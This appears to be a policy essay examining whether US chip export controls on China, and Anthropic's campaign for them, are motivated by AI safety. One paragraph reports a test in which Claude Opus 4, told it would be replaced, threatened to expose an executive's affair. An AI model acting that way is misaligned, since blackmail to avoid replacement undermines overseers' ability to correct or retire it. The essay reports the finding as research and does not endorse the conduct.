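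The Bureau left open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, outside the rule. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open ones. This makes practical sense, because restricting an ability that is already public achieves nothing. But downloadable models are the easiest for an amateur weapon maker to get, and the rule did not stop companies from publishing more powerful ones.

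The table compares the reasons officials gave in each text.

| Text | Military use | Human rights | Misuse by third parties | Accidents and loss of control | Technological lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan, September 2022 | Yes | In passing | No | No | Main reason |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, October 2022 | Main reason | Yes | No | No | China's AI ambitions and chip industry |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, October 2023 | Main reason | Yes | No | No | Mostly as a reason for restraint |
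| White House, October 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | A few phrases | Main reason |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, January 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, prominently | No | Yes |

### Sales for a share of the revenue

In January 2025 the law firm Gibson Dunn expected the "policy drivers" behind the new AI diffusion rule to keep motivating officials under Trump (*BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, 2025). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the Commerce Department announced in May 2025, shortly before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the rule. It told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a replacement. The 2022 and 2023 controls on China stayed in place.

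The Trump administration then began to bargain with those controls. Nvidia had designed a chip for Chinese customers, the H20, with a score just low enough to escape the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20, which stopped the sales. It reversed that decision in July, during trade negotiations with Beijing, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

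The H200, which Trump cleared for sale that December in return for 25% of the revenue, is a much larger concession. Its performance score is more than three times the 2023 limit of 4,800. Under conditions the Commerce Department set in January 2026, China may receive no more than half as many of the chips as American customers buy, an independent laboratory must check the chips before export, and the buyers may not use them for military purposes.

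These conditions do little for AI safety. The laboratory confirms how powerful the chips are but doesn't check how carefully a Chinese company trains or tests its models. The volume cap protects American customers' supply and limits how much computing power China gains. Only the ban on military use addresses one of the original reasons for the controls, and it depends on separating military from civilian uses, which the Bureau said in 2022 was hard to do reliably because of military-civil fusion. By 2026, officials had either found a way to tell these uses apart or decided to accept the risk.

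Lifting an export control in return for money is evidence that officials did not see the chip as a grave danger. Governments do not usually let a rival buy dangerous materials in return for a share of the proceeds. Officials could sincerely have thought the H20 too weak to matter, though this is harder to believe of the H200. Selling American chips might also slow the growth of Chinese suppliers and leave Washington with more influence over Chinese developers, but neither explanation makes the sales a safety measure.

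The sales also fit poorly with the idea of a fixed plan to contain China. A government determined to hold China back as far as possible would not sell it a chip so far above its own export limit. A defender of the containment reading could answer that Washington still withheld Nvidia's best chip, keeping China a step behind while American companies profited. That resembles the older policy of staying a couple of generations ahead, which Sullivan had rejected in 2022. It is a recognisable strategy, but its terms changed with the president and the state of the trade talks.

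Even the Biden officials, whose rules were more consistent, did not describe their policy as purely containment. Sullivan later summed it up on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution as "compete like hell" while using intensive diplomacy to keep the competition from turning into conflict. This is a former official's account of his own policy, and the policy he describes could still include most of what Beijing complains about.

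In 2026 the US government also targeted finished models, threatening sanctions over distillation and briefly imposing controls on two Anthropic models.

### What the controls have done to China

The controls have coincided with a shortage of computing power in China. Wang Qi of Tencent complained of the shortage in May 2025, and CSIS considers it America's largest advantage.

The controls are only part of the reason for that shortage. Chinese chipmakers were already behind before 2022. Beijing has also made its own companies wary of American chips, for instance when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20. Still, Chinese chipmakers cannot freely buy the best foreign chipmaking tools, and US officials wrote the 2022 rule partly to restrict those purchases.

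Evasion reduces the controls' effect by an unknown amount. The Bureau reported in 2023 that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China that contained them. In January 2025, after two rounds of tightening, Sullivan still spoke of "serious circumvention". Neither gave a number of chips. A comparison of data centres in the United States and China would omit the computing power that Chinese companies use elsewhere.

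The controls' effect on AI models is less certain, because models depend on more than chips. In the 2024 memorandum, the White House attributed recent progress to better algorithms, larger investments and more training data, as well as more efficient hardware. Developers can learn about algorithms from published papers, former colleagues and other companies' models, which chip controls do not restrict.

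Companies need computing power to test new algorithms and serve customers, as well as to train models. A Chinese laboratory could therefore match an American model and still be unable to serve as many people or run as many experiments towards the next one. This makes the claim that the controls have an effect easier to support for computing power than for the quality of the best models. Measuring how far the controls have widened the gap between models would require knowing how Chinese laboratories would have done with free access to chips.

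### The five tests applied to the controls

The timing is the clearest evidence against the pretext claim. In 2022 officials justified the controls by citing the US technological lead and the Chinese military. They added frontier models as a military threat in 2023, and did not give amateur weapon makers a prominent place in a chip rule until 2025. The first controls came out almost two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people outside the field paid much attention to AI risk. If safety were a pretext, officials would have needed to cite it when they introduced the controls. They seem instead to have added reasons to an existing policy as they became available. This is compatible with co-optation, but also with officials learning about new risks as the models improved, and the timing alone does not show which happened.

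We can learn less from the rules for American companies. The controls cost those companies sales but did not make them build AI more safely, and the tests in the 2024 memorandum were voluntary. This does not undermine the reasons given for the 2022 and 2023 rules, which officials aimed at a rival's army. It matters more for the Diffusion Rule. A terrorist can misuse an American chatbot without any chips leaving the country, so officials who took that danger seriously had reason to want binding rules at home as well.

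Biden's officials kept the controls despite warnings that foreign competitors would take American companies' customers. They were willing to sacrifice corporate revenue for a national advantage, but that does not demonstrate a concern for safety. Trump's officials relaxed part of the controls when they could get revenue and a trade deal in return. Neither administration used the chip controls to slow American AI development.

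The evidence from the scope of the rules is mixed. Limits based on a chip's performance affect Chinese hospitals and universities as well as the army, and officials knew this. They said they could not tell these users apart. If so, the supervised renting of computing power proposed in *Export Controls Are AI Safety* might have been a workable alternative. The Bureau of Industry and Security considered a related measure in 2023, when it asked for comments on requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. But it treated Chinese use of foreign data centres mainly as a loophole. In the operative text of the Diffusion Rule, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the Bureau warned cloud companies that helping a customer from outside the allied countries to train a very large model carried a "substantial risk" that the customer would export the weights without a licence. The warning applied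 based on the customer's location, regardless of how safely the customer worked.

The US has shown that it can exchange chips for good conduct. Under the Diffusion Rule, companies in much of the world could buy more chips by improving security at their data centres, and governments could double their quotas by changing their own rules. The US made China no such offer. When it loosened the controls on China in 2025 and 2026, it asked for a share of the revenue and a promise about military use, but did not ask Chinese laboratories to test their models, report accidents or admit inspectors.

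## Frontier companies' campaign for controls on China

Chinese critics are right that Anthropic campaigned for chip controls. The company asked for tighter ones throughout 2025, but the US government mostly loosened them. Anthropic wanted the Trump administration to keep the Diffusion Rule, which officials abandoned that May. It also opposed sales of the H20, which the government allowed again that summer, and of the H200, which Trump approved in December. American companies had more success with their complaint that Chinese laboratories were copying their models. Three US security agencies endorsed that complaint in September 2026.

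### What Anthropic asked for

Amodei and Pottinger's *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025) appeared in the Wall Street Journal two weeks before Trump returned to office. Matt Pottinger had been a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. The two proposed that countries through which China might obtain chips should get American chips only if they promised not to help Chinese AI and their data centres met verifiable security standards. They also wanted officials to track AI hardware and keep the largest data centres in the United States and its closest partners. A week later the Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule, which did much of this.

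Later that month DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to American ones at a much lower reported cost, which raised the question of whether the controls had failed. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they had not, because developers who find cheaper ways to train a model spend the savings on training a better one, so the best models keep getting more expensive. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. Smugglers might hide a billion dollars' worth of trade but not a hundred billion, so enforcement would determine whether both countries had such AI or only the United States and its allies did. Because AI can help build better AI, even a temporary American lead might become lasting.

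In April 2025 Anthropic asked the Commerce Department to keep the Diffusion Rule and tighten it. It wanted to lower the rule's exemption for orders of up to 1,700 chips, worth roughly $40 million, because smugglers could place many orders just below the limit. It suggested loosening the rule in one respect, to let countries with well-guarded data centres obtain more chips through agreements between governments. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) argued that the controls would matter more each year because American chips would keep improving while China stayed with older ones, and that by 2027 training a model on the older chips could cost ten times as much.

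That September Anthropic, which already refused to serve customers in China, also barred any organisation, wherever it operated, that was more than half owned by companies based there or in other places it did not serve. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives as reasons that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that such customers might build military applications, distil Claude, or use it to "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and allied countries.

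Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, went further before a Senate subcommittee in December. He asked the government to block exports of H200-class chips, cut Chinese factories off from allied chipmaking tools and repairs, and stop Chinese companies from renting restricted computing power remotely. He also asked officials to consider limiting Chinese companies' access to every American frontier model, as Anthropic had done with Claude. He said the United States and its allies should keep "as large of a lead as possible", a phrase Jake Sullivan had used in 2022, when Chhabra worked for the National Security Council.

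### Safety, democracy and military power

Most of this case concerns military power and democracy. Amodei and Pottinger hoped that leading in AI would "extend American military pre-eminence", and they wanted free societies to set the norms for its use. In the DeepSeek essay, Amodei feared that a China with equally good AI would direct more talent and money to military uses and pull ahead in everything else too. He wrote in a footnote that he wanted to prevent Chinese military dominance, not to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine. Neither text discusses accidents, loss of control or terrorists.

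Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, submitted in April 2025, also discusses misuse by third parties. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave better advice on key steps towards a biological weapon than earlier models had, although it still made critical errors. The company concluded that the United States must keep such technology out of the wrong hands. However, its evidence concerned an American product, while the remedy it defended was a limit on other countries' access to chips.

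Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave safety the most attention. Clark (2025), in *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, told a House committee in June that winning the race was "a necessary but not sufficient achievement", because the United States also had to get safety right. Anthropic had put 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons to an updated version of R1, which refused 4 of them. Two Claude 4 models refused many more, 13 and 12, but that was still only about half of the questions, all of which experts had rated as concerning. Clark (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, added in September that the R1 models were not capable enough to create materially new national security risks.

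Clark's example of an accident came from Anthropic's own tests. Researchers set up Claude Opus 4 as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the executive responsible for the change was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark told the committee that models from every major AI laboratory behaved similarly in tests, then concluded that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". In support, Clark noted that DeepSeek, unlike the American frontier companies, had published no policy for testing its models for dangerous behaviour. But if models from every major laboratory behave this way, the finding is as good a reason to work with Chinese researchers as to stay ahead of them.

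Some test results also support the argument about democracy. When Anthropic had R1 moderate online content, R1's decisions reflected known Chinese Communist Party restrictions. R1 was also harsher on posts that criticised human rights violations by other governments, including the US government.

### A lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the policy paper that Chinese state media attacked that May, describes a scenario with such a lead, in which China does not match the 2028 American models until 2029 or 2030. In the paper's other scenario, Chinese models trail by only a few months. Anthropic puts the gap at the time of writing at several months or more. It attributes Chinese laboratories' ability to stay so close to their skill, their use of smuggled chips and foreign data centres, and their distillation of American models. It argues that if Washington closed off the chips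 and the distillation, a shortage of computing power would hold China back. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

The paper's military argument is mostly about hacking. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos first, the Communist Party would have been the first to have a system that finds and combines software flaws by itself. The democratic argument is that governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could replace those people. On safety, Anthropic argues that a close race would tempt both sides to cut corners and that Chinese laboratories already do less safety work. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by the previous year.

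Anthropic also wants American companies to win the market. In its preferred world, American AI is "the backbone of the global economy" and Chinese firms compete only in "a narrow group of autocracies". Preventing hacking or loss of control would not require that result. Anthropic's reason is political, since Beijing would gain influence over countries that depend on Chinese data centres and models. The result would also be worth a great deal of money to Anthropic.

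Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but writes that the prospects are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". It expects the lead to give Washington leverage over Beijing. It offers no example of a lead having this effect, and some Chinese experts in the unofficial meetings expect the reverse, because they think Washington seeks negotiated limits when its lead is small. A country two years behind would also have good reason to suspect that a shared limit would make the gap permanent, which was the point of Chen's comparison with carbon quotas.

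### Ding's objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied about two weeks later in the ChinAI newsletter, for which he translates Chinese writing on AI. He has also written a book on how new technologies affect the power of nations. His reply, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, compares Anthropic's paper to religious dogma and disputes seven of its assumptions.

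Ding first objects to the deadline, asking why Amodei's January 2025 forecast of transformative AI in 2026 or 2027 has moved to 2028. It may not have moved, since Anthropic expects such systems "to have arrived" by 2028, which fits the earlier forecast. AI also improved quickly in 2026. With access to Mythos, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Ding also argues more generally that the controls may push China to build its own advanced chip industry, which matters little if AI transforms the balance of power in two years, but much more if it takes ten.

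Ding has a better case on how slowly new technology spreads. Anthropic claims that a government could deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, including electricity, and found that economies and armed forces took a long time to absorb them. Electricity took decades to change armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding allows that AI may spread faster if it speeds up its own development, but people still have to reorganise their work around it. When three OpenAI engineers had AI write all the code for a product, they spent every Friday for a time cleaning up its code.

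Hacking needs much less reorganisation. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. According to Chhabra, the model carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work without human help. Anthropic's claim about speed is therefore well supported for cyberattacks, but not for the overall military balance.

Ding also doubts that China would make better use of equally good models, since Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. Ding rejects the idea that the world must be either led by democracies or shaped by authoritarian governments. American and Chinese AI are already mixed together. The American start-up Perplexity has offered subscribers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and before that a version of R1 retrained to remove censorship. Ding sees no reason why Chinese success in AI should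 spread repression to countries that do not already want it, and points out that the internet did not make China democratic. Chinese models could therefore be nearly as good as American ones without changing most countries' political systems, which weakens the case for making large sacrifices to keep China behind.

Ding accepts Anthropic's point that Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might have given Beijing early access to a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. Ding also welcomes the company's wish for safety talks, but warns that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, especially if future agreements rely on the chips themselves for verification. Ding's charge of dogmatism is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety is a pretext, since dogmatists believe what they preach. But Ding also suspects some calculation, and accuses Anthropic of invoking an emergency for its own purposes.

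### The other American companies

OpenAI used the rivalry with China to argue for fewer restrictions at home. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, it described DeepSeek as subsidised and controlled by the Chinese state. It also asked for relief from US states' AI laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted material, arguing that the United States could otherwise lose its lead, though neither measure would have made American AI safer.

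Companies that earn money from chips and data centres opposed some of the controls Anthropic wanted. Microsoft, which sells cloud computing around the world, objected in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, published in early 2025, that the Diffusion Rule capped exports to fast-growing markets and would help China spread its own AI there. Google told the White House that the rule put a disproportionate burden on American cloud providers. Nvidia, which sells most of the restricted chips, also wanted looser controls. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* noted that Anthropic's support for stronger controls set it apart from Microsoft and Nvidia.

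Both camps appealed to the goal of beating China. Anthropic argued that weak export limits would help Beijing, and Microsoft argued that strict ones would. Each company's position also suited its business, since Anthropic sells access to models and buys computing power, while Nvidia and Microsoft supply it. Anthropic would have taken the same position whether it was sincere or driven by money, so this pattern is weak evidence about its motives. The disagreement does show that American industry had no common plan to restrict chip exports to China.

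### The distillation dispute

Distillation uses a strong model, usually called the teacher, to train a weaker one, the student. A developer sends the teacher many prompts, such as programming problems, collects the answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student can learn the steps as well as the result. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, a use that Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls legitimate. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

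Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had done this to Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press (2026) that separating such traffic from legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

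OpenAI had written to the House committee on China eleven days earlier. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. Yusuf Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, testified that April that Google and xAI had made similar accusations against Chinese companies. The rival American companies also began sharing information about distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fudan University researchers.

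US officials soon took up the complaint. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology policy director, accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). After Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, officials said they would treat small-scale or authorised distillation as normal, but large campaigns that relied on fake accounts or broke companies' terms as theft. OpenAI had taken the issue to Congress. But Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was asked whether distillation was a technical or a policy problem, he called it "definitely a technical issue".

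The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on 8 September accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American AI models. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and alleged that Moonshot alone had distilled 18 American models. They also disputed the $5.6 million training cost that had made DeepSeek famous, arguing that it left out the cost of the distilled data.

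The agencies were more careful about Beijing's role. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this falls short of accusing the government of ordering them. The agencies also advised American companies to give suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. A customer whom a company wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing why.

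China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. It called distillation a common and neutral technique for "mutual learning among AI models" and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly in computing power, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, but said it was willing to hold constructive talks. In July the ministry had denied that there was any evidence against Chinese companies. That denial is hard to believe in full, because Anthropic cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation of American models the "back door" on which Chinese laboratories depend.

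Beijing has a better case on the law. In the 2028 paper, Anthropic asked for legislation to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests that existing law leaves room for doubt. American companies are also poorly placed to accuse others, because authors and media organisations have sued them for training on copyrighted work without permission. Ding notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. Distillation is common, but that does not excuse dishonest ways of getting the data, such as using fake accounts or evading a company's ban on Chinese customers.

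Much of this dispute is about intellectual property. It becomes a safety issue when a model trained on another model's outputs gains a dangerous ability without the original's safeguards. A model trained on Claude's answers to programming problems, for example, does not learn from them which requests Claude would refuse. Chinese laboratories also often publish their models' weights, so users can remove any safeguards the developers added.

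The distillation allegations are also convenient for supporters of chip controls. If Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones, critics can say that the controls have failed. Supporters can reply that China got around the controls by distilling American models, so the controls should be stricter. That may be true, but supporters need to say how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Otherwise they could treat almost any Chinese success as a reason to tighten the controls.

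### Money, staff and earlier beliefs

Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in weaker Chinese rivals. Moonshot's models are cheaper than theirs, and Axios reported that American companies were increasingly choosing such alternatives by July 2026. Controls that leave Chinese laboratories short of chips, or sanctions that deter their customers, would protect American developers' prices.

The ban on Chinese-owned customers is the best evidence that Anthropic's motives are not purely commercial. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that the ban could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions in revenue and called it the first by a major American AI company. Chhabra told senators that the company had put national security ahead of its "near-term profit interest". The ban could still increase profits later, because it also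 makes it harder for competitors to learn from Claude. But most American companies did not make the same choice, and a company that cared only about sales could have kept the customers while lobbying for chip controls.

Several people who made American AI policy under Biden now work for Anthropic. Besides Chhabra, they include Elizabeth Kelly, a former White House economic aide who later directed the US AI Safety Institute. Officials wrote the first chip controls before these moves, so the new jobs do not explain the controls. More likely, Anthropic hired people who already shared its views on China, which would explain why its testimony sounds like Sullivan's speech. The hires also give the company unusually good knowledge of how to influence the government. Ding worries about the effect on debate, because many people qualified to criticise Anthropic's China policy now work there or hope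 to.

These hires were also a political liability under Trump. RealClearPolicy's *The AI Arms Race* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, quotes a former Trump official who called Anthropic "a safe haven for Biden officials". A company that wanted only favours from the new administration would probably have hired different people.

Amodei's worries about AI are older than the commercial rivalry with China, so he did not invent them to hurt Chinese competitors. In 2016, he and several colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, about accidents caused by machine learning systems that behave in unintended ways. This was six years before the first chip controls and seven before DeepSeek existed.

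### The five tests applied to the companies

Anthropic does want some rules for American developers. *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, which it published in July 2025, called for transparency standards for developers alongside strict export controls. Clark wanted the government to test American models as well as foreign ones. But Anthropic treated the two countries very unevenly. It wanted the law to deny chips to China, while it praised a voluntary testing agreement that left it with "full autonomy" over when to release its own models. When a member of Congress asked whether open models that pose national security risks should need guardrails or licences, Clark answered only that the government should be able to test them. OpenAI's position was more uneven still, since it asked for relief from state laws.

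The customer ban cost Anthropic money but required little sacrifice from the United States, and the company justified it on national security grounds. Anthropic did not ask American laboratories to slow down in any of its 2025 documents on China or in the 2028 paper, which treats a bigger lead as the way to make room for caution. Three weeks later, however, Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* called for the option of a pause that would include American laboratories. The slowdown proposal of September 2026 further tests whether the company would accept that sacrifice.

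The timing of Amodei's warnings is strong evidence that his concern about accidents is not a pretext. It is weaker evidence about the China campaign, in which accidents play a small part. In his two articles of January 2025, Amodei argues openly for American military and technological leadership, so he is hardly using safety as a cover. The record fits co-optation better, because by 2026 Anthropic was using safety, together with democracy and military power, to support a policy that would also give American companies most of the world market.

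Anthropic has not proposed relaxing the controls in exchange for safety measures that outsiders could verify. Clark said the controls preserve America's "bargaining position in establishing international norms", and wanted the Bureau of Industry and Security to have enough money to verify future agreements. Both remarks leave room for a deal, but Clark did not say what China would have to do to get one. Chhabra seemed to leave less room, telling senators that the main question was how to keep China behind in chips and chipmaking tools "for as long as possible".

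The scope of Anthropic's demands is hardest to reconcile with its stated aims. Amodei wrote that everyone should benefit from AI and that the goal was only to prevent military dominance. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* proposes supervised renting, which might achieve both aims, as might supervised access to American models. Anthropic wants to block both arrangements. It has reasons to distrust supervision, since Beijing can compel companies to cooperate and state-sponsored hackers have already misused Claude. But its own ban makes no exception for harmless work, so a Chinese-owned hospital in Singapore may not use Claude even to summarise medical research.

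## Arguments within the safety community for beating China

Early members of the safety community mostly saw a race to build advanced AI as a danger in itself. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) described teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, each tempted to skimp on precautions to win. The paper came from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University centre that studied threats to human survival. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, warned that even describing AI development as a race could do harm. But by 2024 some of the best-known people who worried about AI wanted the United States to win the race, and Anthropic campaigned for chip controls on similar grounds.

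### Where the race argument came from

The fear of losing to China began outside the safety community. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, it took hold in American technology and defence circles in 2017, when Beijing published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year, Facebook's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Defence companies soon used the same warning to argue for more military AI.

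The safety community gave a stronger reason for the fear. Many of its members expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans at almost all intellectual work. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, three ideas the community had long discussed became popular in Washington: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Anyone who believes all three has good reason to care which country builds AGI first.

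Staff and money also connected the community to the government. Jason Matheny had researched threats to human survival at the Future of Humanity Institute before working at the National Security Commission on AI, which in 2021 called for tighter controls on chipmaking tools. Citing a report in Wired, Transformer names Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and the White House adviser Ben Buchanan among the people behind the 2022 chip controls. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded CSET and RAND, two research organisations that influenced the Biden administration, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. The foundation is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses, and the article's author has written a paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh. The account therefore comes from the part of the safety community that opposes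 racing.

Transformer reports that concern about AGI partly drove the 2022 controls, although the published rule does not mention it. If so, some officials held a belief common in the safety community but left it out of their public case, so it was not a pretext for the controls. But these officials reportedly worried about Chinese dominance through AGI, which is a different concern from accidents.

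The technology analyst Paul Triolo describes a similar change of focus in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He writes that in 2021 and 2022, people wanted to prevent the misuse of advanced AI in general. The concern then narrowed to China as an authoritarian state that might misuse AI or reach AGI first and use it for strategic advantage. American policy then combined support for American companies pursuing AGI with efforts to slow China down.

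### Supporters of an American lead

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes an "entente" of democracies that would develop AI quickly while restricting its rivals' access to chips. Amodei credited the idea to a RAND draft. In Transformer's summary, authoritarian countries could share in AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, and would otherwise face a superior military equipped with AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Amodei's hope that this superiority would lead to an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

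Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published the essay series *Situational Awareness* that June. He expected superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to decide the military balance, and wanted a trillion-dollar programme of computing and energy infrastructure to stay ahead of China. He also gave the clearest safety reason for a lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his argument that the United States could "cash in" parts of its lead to do extra work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Washington could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

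Shortly afterwards Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund's size is more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer. He therefore profits when others accept his forecast, although his investing in it also suggests that he believes it.

*Export Controls Are AI Safety* relies less on American virtue. It compares the controls to nuclear non-proliferation, where it argues that the best policy is to keep the weapons from other countries while cooperating with them on nuclear power and waste. Restrictions without cooperation come second, and cooperation without restrictions comes last. For AI, it proposes that some organisations work on the controls while others build relationships with Chinese experts. But it concedes that current frontier models seem well below the threshold of danger, so the safety case for limiting Chinese ones is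 "not immediately clear". Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos is a reason to doubt that models are well below that threshold for hacking.

### Opponents and a middle position

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and prominent campaigner on AI risk, answered Amodei directly in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He called the strategy fundamentally flawed and against US national security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. He also reported that some people in these circles privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". Chinese critics could use that remark, but it comes from an opponent of the strategy who doesn't name the people he describes.

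In a later post, Tegmark wrote that the safety community had increasingly split into two camps. One wants to "race to superintelligence safely", on the grounds that superintelligence is inevitable and their own side had better build it. There seems to be no survey of how many people belong to each camp. The effective altruism movement funds much AI safety work, and someone who shared Tegmark's post on a forum for its members concluded "with dismay", in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, that most of the movement's money, power and influence was on the racing side. This is the impression of one opponent of racing, and people with money and influence may not share the views of the majority.

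*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) takes a middle position. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on AI. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts. He had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that America "must win the AI war".

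*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the same abilities that would trigger it, and nobody could verify that the other side had stopped. It also rejects an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a congressional commission on China had recommended in 2024. It argues that satellites could easily spot such a project and that China would not wait for it to succeed.

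"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts a standoff between the US and China similar to nuclear deterrence. Each power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that sought dominance or risked losing control of its AI. Each might start with spying and secret tampering, then move to open cyberattacks and, in the worst case, strikes on data centres. The two would still compete in areas such as chipmaking and drones, and both would keep advanced chips from terrorists and small hostile states.

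Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to enriched uranium and want China to guard its own supply too. They think no country can realistically keep capable AI to itself. This position is much milder than what Anthropic asked for. Still, their example of smuggling is a company in Singapore that diverts chips to China, not to a terrorist group or a small state. They write that their strategy "echoes the Cold War framework of deterrence, nonproliferation, and containment", and they want the Western world to stay at the forefront.

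### Does a lead make AI safer?

The supporters give several reasons for wanting to beat China, including democracy and military power. The part of their case that concerns safety has five premises:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI soon.
2. A lead over China gives the United States time for caution.
3. The leader will spend that time on safety.
4. Controls on China widen the lead.
5. China does not respond in ways that cancel the gain.

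If all five premises are true, controls on China make AI safer. Supporters usually defend the ones about timing and chips, and say less about how the leader and China would behave.

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many experts now expect this within a decade. Progress in 2026 supports the shorter estimates, since Claude already writes most of the code Anthropic merges.

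It is less clear that someone will build powerful AI whatever the United States does. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that supporters commonly say China would race anyway. Amodei has called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would continue. But the Chinese government's main AI plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and Beijing has not gathered its computing power into one national project, according to Transformer. China's economic planners compare AI with electricity and the steam engine, technologies that matter because whole economies adopt them.

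Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. In his book chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he writes that people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and a government need not publish its most ambitious plans. Still, American companies have far more computing power, so the "someone" most likely to build very powerful AI soon is a company that American law could slow down.

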